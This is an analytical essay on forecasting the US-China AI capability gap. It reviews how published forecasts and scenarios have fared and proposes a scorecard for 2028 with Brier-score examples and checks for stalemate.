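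Scenario planners can answer that Tetlock's experts went wrong when asked for probabilities, and many planners advise against asking for them. Tversky and Kahneman also accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but they warned against using a scenario as the main way to estimate how likely something is.

Forecasters can also learn to avoid these errors. The US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 in which volunteers put probabilities on world events. Some volunteers took training in scenario thinking that taught them to identify drivers, consider best and worst cases and make the probabilities of their options add to 100%, according to Collins's *Better forecasting*. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a related course on common errors of judgement, which took less than an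 hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11%.

The defence works well for a set of scenarios like CFG's, which a minister can use to test one plan against several futures. It works less well for Anthropic's paper, which presents a pair of futures designed to support a policy. A member of Congress who reads it has to decide whether tighter controls are worth imposing. That depends on how likely they are to work, so readers will estimate a probability even if Anthropic doesn't give one.

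### What forecasters have said about the gap

Few people have put a number and a date on the gap between American and Chinese models. These are the clearest examples from 2025 and early 2026:

| When | Who | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | China is 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 | Close so far, since the gap is 6 or 7 months |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | China is 3 to 6 months behind and catching up, but unlikely to overtake the US lastingly by 2030 | The gap has not closed, and 2030 is too far off to judge |
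| Summer 2025 | David Sacks | The US is "maybe three to six months ahead" | Sacks has since said six to nine months |
| January 2026 | Lin Junyang of Alibaba | Under a 20% chance that China overtakes the US in 3 to 5 years | Open until 2029 to 2031 |

The three 2025 figures are the same but rest on different evidence. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) relied on benchmarks, expert opinion and Elo scores. Elo scores, the kind of rating Arena uses, tend to make models look closer together than harder tests do. The company, which sells intelligence about security threats, also expected Chinese models to beat American ones at times and in certain sectors. That happened in July 2026, when Kimi K3 led Arena's rankings for building web pages.

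Sacks, a technology investor, gave no source for the figure. In the same interview, reported in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei and proposed a test of who had won. Under it, the United States has won if about 80% of the world uses American AI technology in five years, and has lost if Huawei has 80%. The test has a date and a number, but it doesn't cover results in between, such as a split of 60% to 40%.

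Epoch AI estimated that the gap between US and Chinese models averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best estimate now is six or seven. A 2025 forecast of no change would have been slightly more accurate than all three forecasters' predictions. Forecasts of a big change by 2028 should be judged by whether they beat a no-change forecast.

Lin's estimate is unusual because it includes a probability. Chip.pl reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, thought the US-China gap might widen, since American labs keep many of their advanced models private. It also reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years might be Chinese, because China has scaled up other technologies quickly, such as electric cars. Lin and Yao could both be right, since Lin's 20% is not a small chance. Neither said how anyone would recognise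 that China had overtaken the United States.

There seems to be no expert survey or prediction market on how many months apart the two countries will be in AI at the end of 2028. The closest is a survey of forecasts about general AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares those forecasts with what happened. The forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' sales to be about half of what they turned out to be. Since these forecasters overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated sales, forecasts of the gap between two countries could easily be wrong in either direction.

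### How AI 2027 has done

The AI Futures Project has compared its scenario with events three times in 2026. It writes a detailed scenario, later checks how quickly events are following it, and then adjusts the dates.

The first check, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the expected pace and that most of the others were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

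The 65% score comes from averaging by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, or a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group chose the method that gave the lower score because it cares more about what models can do. The lowest component, 17% for how much AI speeds up software research, drew criticism on the blog Second Thoughts. One of the scenario's writers replied that it was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The 17% therefore reflected a change in the writers' opinion more than slow progress that year.

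Outsiders have the same trouble with averages. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April it counted 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 22 as emerging or not yet testable, and four as behind. Without the 22 that lack a clear verdict, the success rate is 87%.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of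 such a speed-up by November.

The group went from behind schedule to ahead of it within a year, which shows the weakness of grading by pace. A 65% pace predicts when the next milestone will come only if the pace holds, and the scenario's central claim is that it won't. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi still thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is slightly less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, and suggests that many people are now making changes they should have made months ago.

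The August check found the scenario's prediction that China would be "about six months behind" in mid-2026 basically right. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, but the check treated that figure as doubtful because, if China had been four months behind in August, it would already have had a model about as good as Mythos Preview, and it apparently didn't.

The same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects or made buying chips a top priority, as it does from 2026 in the scenario. The AI Futures Project had used that merger to explain why China would be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's chips. The forecast gap was about right, but the merger hasn't happened. China may instead have stayed close by following American labs, partly by distilling their models. If so, a national project would narrow the gap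 further, and effective defences against distillation would widen it. The scenario's accuracy about the gap in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence for its 2028 figure than it would be if the merger had happened.

### Other public records

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the United States had to win a race with China to superintelligence. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its predictions in June. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. That error matters more than its share of the eight suggests, because Chinese labs release most of the leading open models, and a race is harder to win if a good substitute for the leader's model is free to download a few months later.

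The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Without such rules, a verdict is easy to soften afterwards. Aschenbrenner predicted that a leading company would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026, and the best company had reached $60 billion by spring. *How did Leopold do* (2026) graded this as a clear miss. A reader commented that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad with months to go, and its grader agreed that the rating seemed a bit harsh and changed the wording.

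The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is admirable, but a 48% success rate can show skill only if the questions were hard, and the report gives no probabilities that would help readers judge their difficulty.

Readers can also check a forecast before its end date by watching whether its assumptions hold. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed five assumptions behind American AI policy, with reasons each might hold or fail and things to watch. One was that Washington could confine Chinese AI mostly to its home market. By that autumn Chinese open models were popular with developers abroad, so the assumption had failed well before 2028. Rhodium also expected Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory chips to help only briefly, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that it runs out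 in 2026.

### A scorecard for 31 December 2028

A forecast of the gap needs a question that people who disagree about AI would answer the same way once the scores are known. One such question is how many months before 31 December 2028 an American model first scored as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best Chinese model does on that date. Each forecaster divides 100% probability among three bands.

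| Band | Gap on that date | Forecasts it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 12 months or more | Anthropic's good scenario |
| Short lead | 3 to 12 months | *AI 2027*; no change from today |
| Parity, or a Chinese lead | Under 3 months, or China ahead | The AI Futures Project's later comments about 2030, if they came true early |

Anthropic's bad scenario, with China "only a few months behind", falls on the line between the second and third bands.

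Epoch AI revises old scores, so the forecasters should agree to use the scores it publishes on a fixed later date, such as 31 March 2029. Waiting until then would also give testers time to run models released in December. The forecasters should measure the gap in months from the first American model that equalled or beat the Chinese model's score. Epoch's own rule would usually give a shorter gap.

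The forecasts should be judged only on models that the public can use, dated from their public release, because outsiders can't check when a company first had a model. However, delayed American releases would make the public gap look smaller than the real one. A second measure, which dates models from their first use inside the company wherever companies disclose it, would show the difference. A third could average the gaps measured at the end of each month of 2028, so that one Chinese release in late December doesn't determine the result.

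The index may be discontinued before 2029, or models may score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. The forecasters should name a substitute now, such as CAISI's general comparison, and cancel the question if that no longer exists either.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the intelligence tournaments used. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* defines it as the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2.

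Suppose a confident forecaster gives 70% to a long lead, 20% to a short lead and 10% to parity, and a cautious one gives 40%, 40% and 20%. If the short lead happens, the confident forecaster scores 0.7² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.1² = 1.14. The cautious one scores 0.4² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.56, which is better because lower is better. The table also includes a forecaster who expects little change and one who has no idea.

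| Forecast: long, short, parity | Score if long lead | Score if short lead | Score if parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 10, 80, 10 | 1.46 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| A third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The confident forecast scores very well if the long lead happens and badly otherwise. If the true chance of parity is 10%, it beats the cautious forecast on average only when the true chance of a long lead is above 56%. Someone who believes the chances are 40%, 40% and 20% but reports 70%, 20% and 10% to sound decisive should expect a worse average score, 0.78 instead of 0.64.

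The Brier score ignores the order of the bands. Suppose a long lead happens and two forecasters each gave it 20%. The first put 70% on a short lead and 10% on parity, and the second put 10% on a short lead and 70% on parity. Both score 1.14, although the first was closer, since a short lead is nearer to a long one. The ranked probability score accounts for this by adding up the probabilities from one end of the scale before squaring the differences. It gives the first forecaster 0.65 and the second 1.13. It suits a question where gaps of 11.9 and 12.1 months fall in different bands.

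One outcome can't show who forecasts well. Things with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the confident forecaster could be right about the odds and still score 1.14. The research team that scored the intelligence tournaments used more than 500 questions. The gap in 2028 needs a set of smaller ones that forecasters can settle sooner:

- What is the gap on 31 December 2027, under the same rules?
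- Will the American rule on rented computing power still be in force on that day?
- Will Huawei's AI chips make up more than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2028, by Epoch AI's estimate?
- Will ByteDance's best model at the end of 2027 score as high as Moonshot's, if ByteDance still refuses to distill other companies' models?

A forecaster who overrates chip controls will probably get several of these questions wrong together, but the answers would still show which step of an argument failed. If Anthropic gave a probability for each question and for the 2028 gap, readers could tell whether it had misjudged how much computing power matters or misjudged the politics.

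### A separate test for stalemate

None of this measures whether either country has gained lasting power over the other. That takes a separate question, and people will have to judge the answer. Seven judges, chosen in 2027 from the United States, China and other countries, could meet in early 2029 and answer these:

- Could either country, with the help of AI, destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons to escape retaliation?
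- Did either country give up something important, such as territory or a weapons programme, because of the other's advantage in AI, with no sign of getting it back?
- Could either country switch off AI systems that the other's economy or armed forces can't do without?

If a majority answers no to all three, the result is a stalemate. The first question follows CFG's definition of a decisive advantage, and the others cover milder kinds of dominance. The answers can differ from what the size of the lead would suggest. In late 1948, for example, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, yet the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin.

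The judges could get the outcome wrong, because a government that had secretly gained access to its rival's power grid wouldn't tell them. An apparent stalemate might also turn out not to be one in a crisis. The judges should publish their reasons and expect to revise their judgments.

Forecasters should estimate the size of the gap and the chance of dominance together. Suppose two people both give a 40% chance to a long lead, 40% to a short lead and 20% to parity. They also agree that the chance of dominance is 3% after a short lead and 2% after parity, but one thinks it is 10% after a long lead and the other thinks it is 50%. Their overall chances of dominance are then about 6% and 22%, so they could disagree sharply about whether to spend heavily on widening the gap even though they agree about its likely size.

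### Forecasts that change what happens

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If Congress reads about China closing the gap and tightens the controls, and the gap then grows, Anthropic's bad scenario doesn't happen. The 2028 gap alone wouldn't show whether the warning was mistaken, as critics could claim, or effective, as Anthropic could.

The AI Futures Project has already faced this problem. It wants the companies to pause, or at least slow down substantially, so it hopes to be wrong about 2027. Until August, it was unclear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had been assuming that governments wouldn't. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. Zvi similarly says that pacing or a pause would lengthen the timelines.

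A condition such as "if progress is as fast as is technically possible" is honest, but it can become an excuse for a wrong forecast because it is hardly ever met. Conditions should be checkable. For example, a forecaster could give a 45% chance of a long lead if the rule on rented computing power is still in force at the end of 2027, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Only one of these forecasts will apply. The 30-point difference is how much the forecaster expects the chance of a long lead to change with the rule, which is what a policymaker most wants to know.

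That difference reflects both the effect of the policy and the conditions that lead Washington to keep it. Washington is more likely to keep a rule if Chinese models are catching up fast, so long leads could be rarer in the futures with the rule even if the rule helps. Forecasters could reduce this distortion by giving probabilities with and without the rule for the same starting gap, such as seven months at the end of 2027.

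Some forecasts change policy without changing what they predict, as the exaggerated American forecasts of Soviet missiles did. Recorded Future compares this "missile gap" with the present competition over AI and says reliable figures came only in 1961, when satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites. President Johnson said in 1967 that the United States had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". If American officials overestimate how close China is, they may cut safety work or spend heavily without need. If they underestimate it, they may give up a lead they need. Most Chinese models can be downloaded by anyone, which makes them much easier to inspect than Soviet missiles were, so errors about the gap between public models should last weeks or months instead of years. Errors about the secret models on both sides could last longer, because those models are harder to inspect.

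### Forecasters with a stake

Almost everyone who forecasts the US-China AI gap wants something, such as sales, chip licences or a slowdown. Ignoring them all would leave almost nobody who knows the subject well.

One test of a forecast is whether the advice based on it would change if the number did. Sacks put the lead at three to six months and warned against excessive regulation. A year later he put it at six to nine months, used that to argue that every month counted, and warned against excessive regulation again. If the lead can grow this much without changing the conclusion, the conclusion doesn't depend on the lead. Anthropic could pass this test by saying what gap at the end of 2027 would persuade it that tighter controls weren't working.

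Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, but it isn't always clear which those are. An Alibaba engineer who doubts that China will overtake the United States seems to be speaking against his own interest, but he might also be asking Beijing for money and chips. The AI Futures Project deserves more trust because it published a low grade for its own scenario and admitted in November that its model had been wrong, although the correction also strengthened its case for a pause.

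A forecaster's stake in the outcome matters least when the forecast has a number, a date and a rule for settling it, because the forecaster then has something to lose by exaggerating. Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project could each fill in the three bands in an afternoon, and a neutral group such as Metaculus could hold the answers and score them in 2029. If a company declined, policymakers would have reason to place less confidence in its scenarios.
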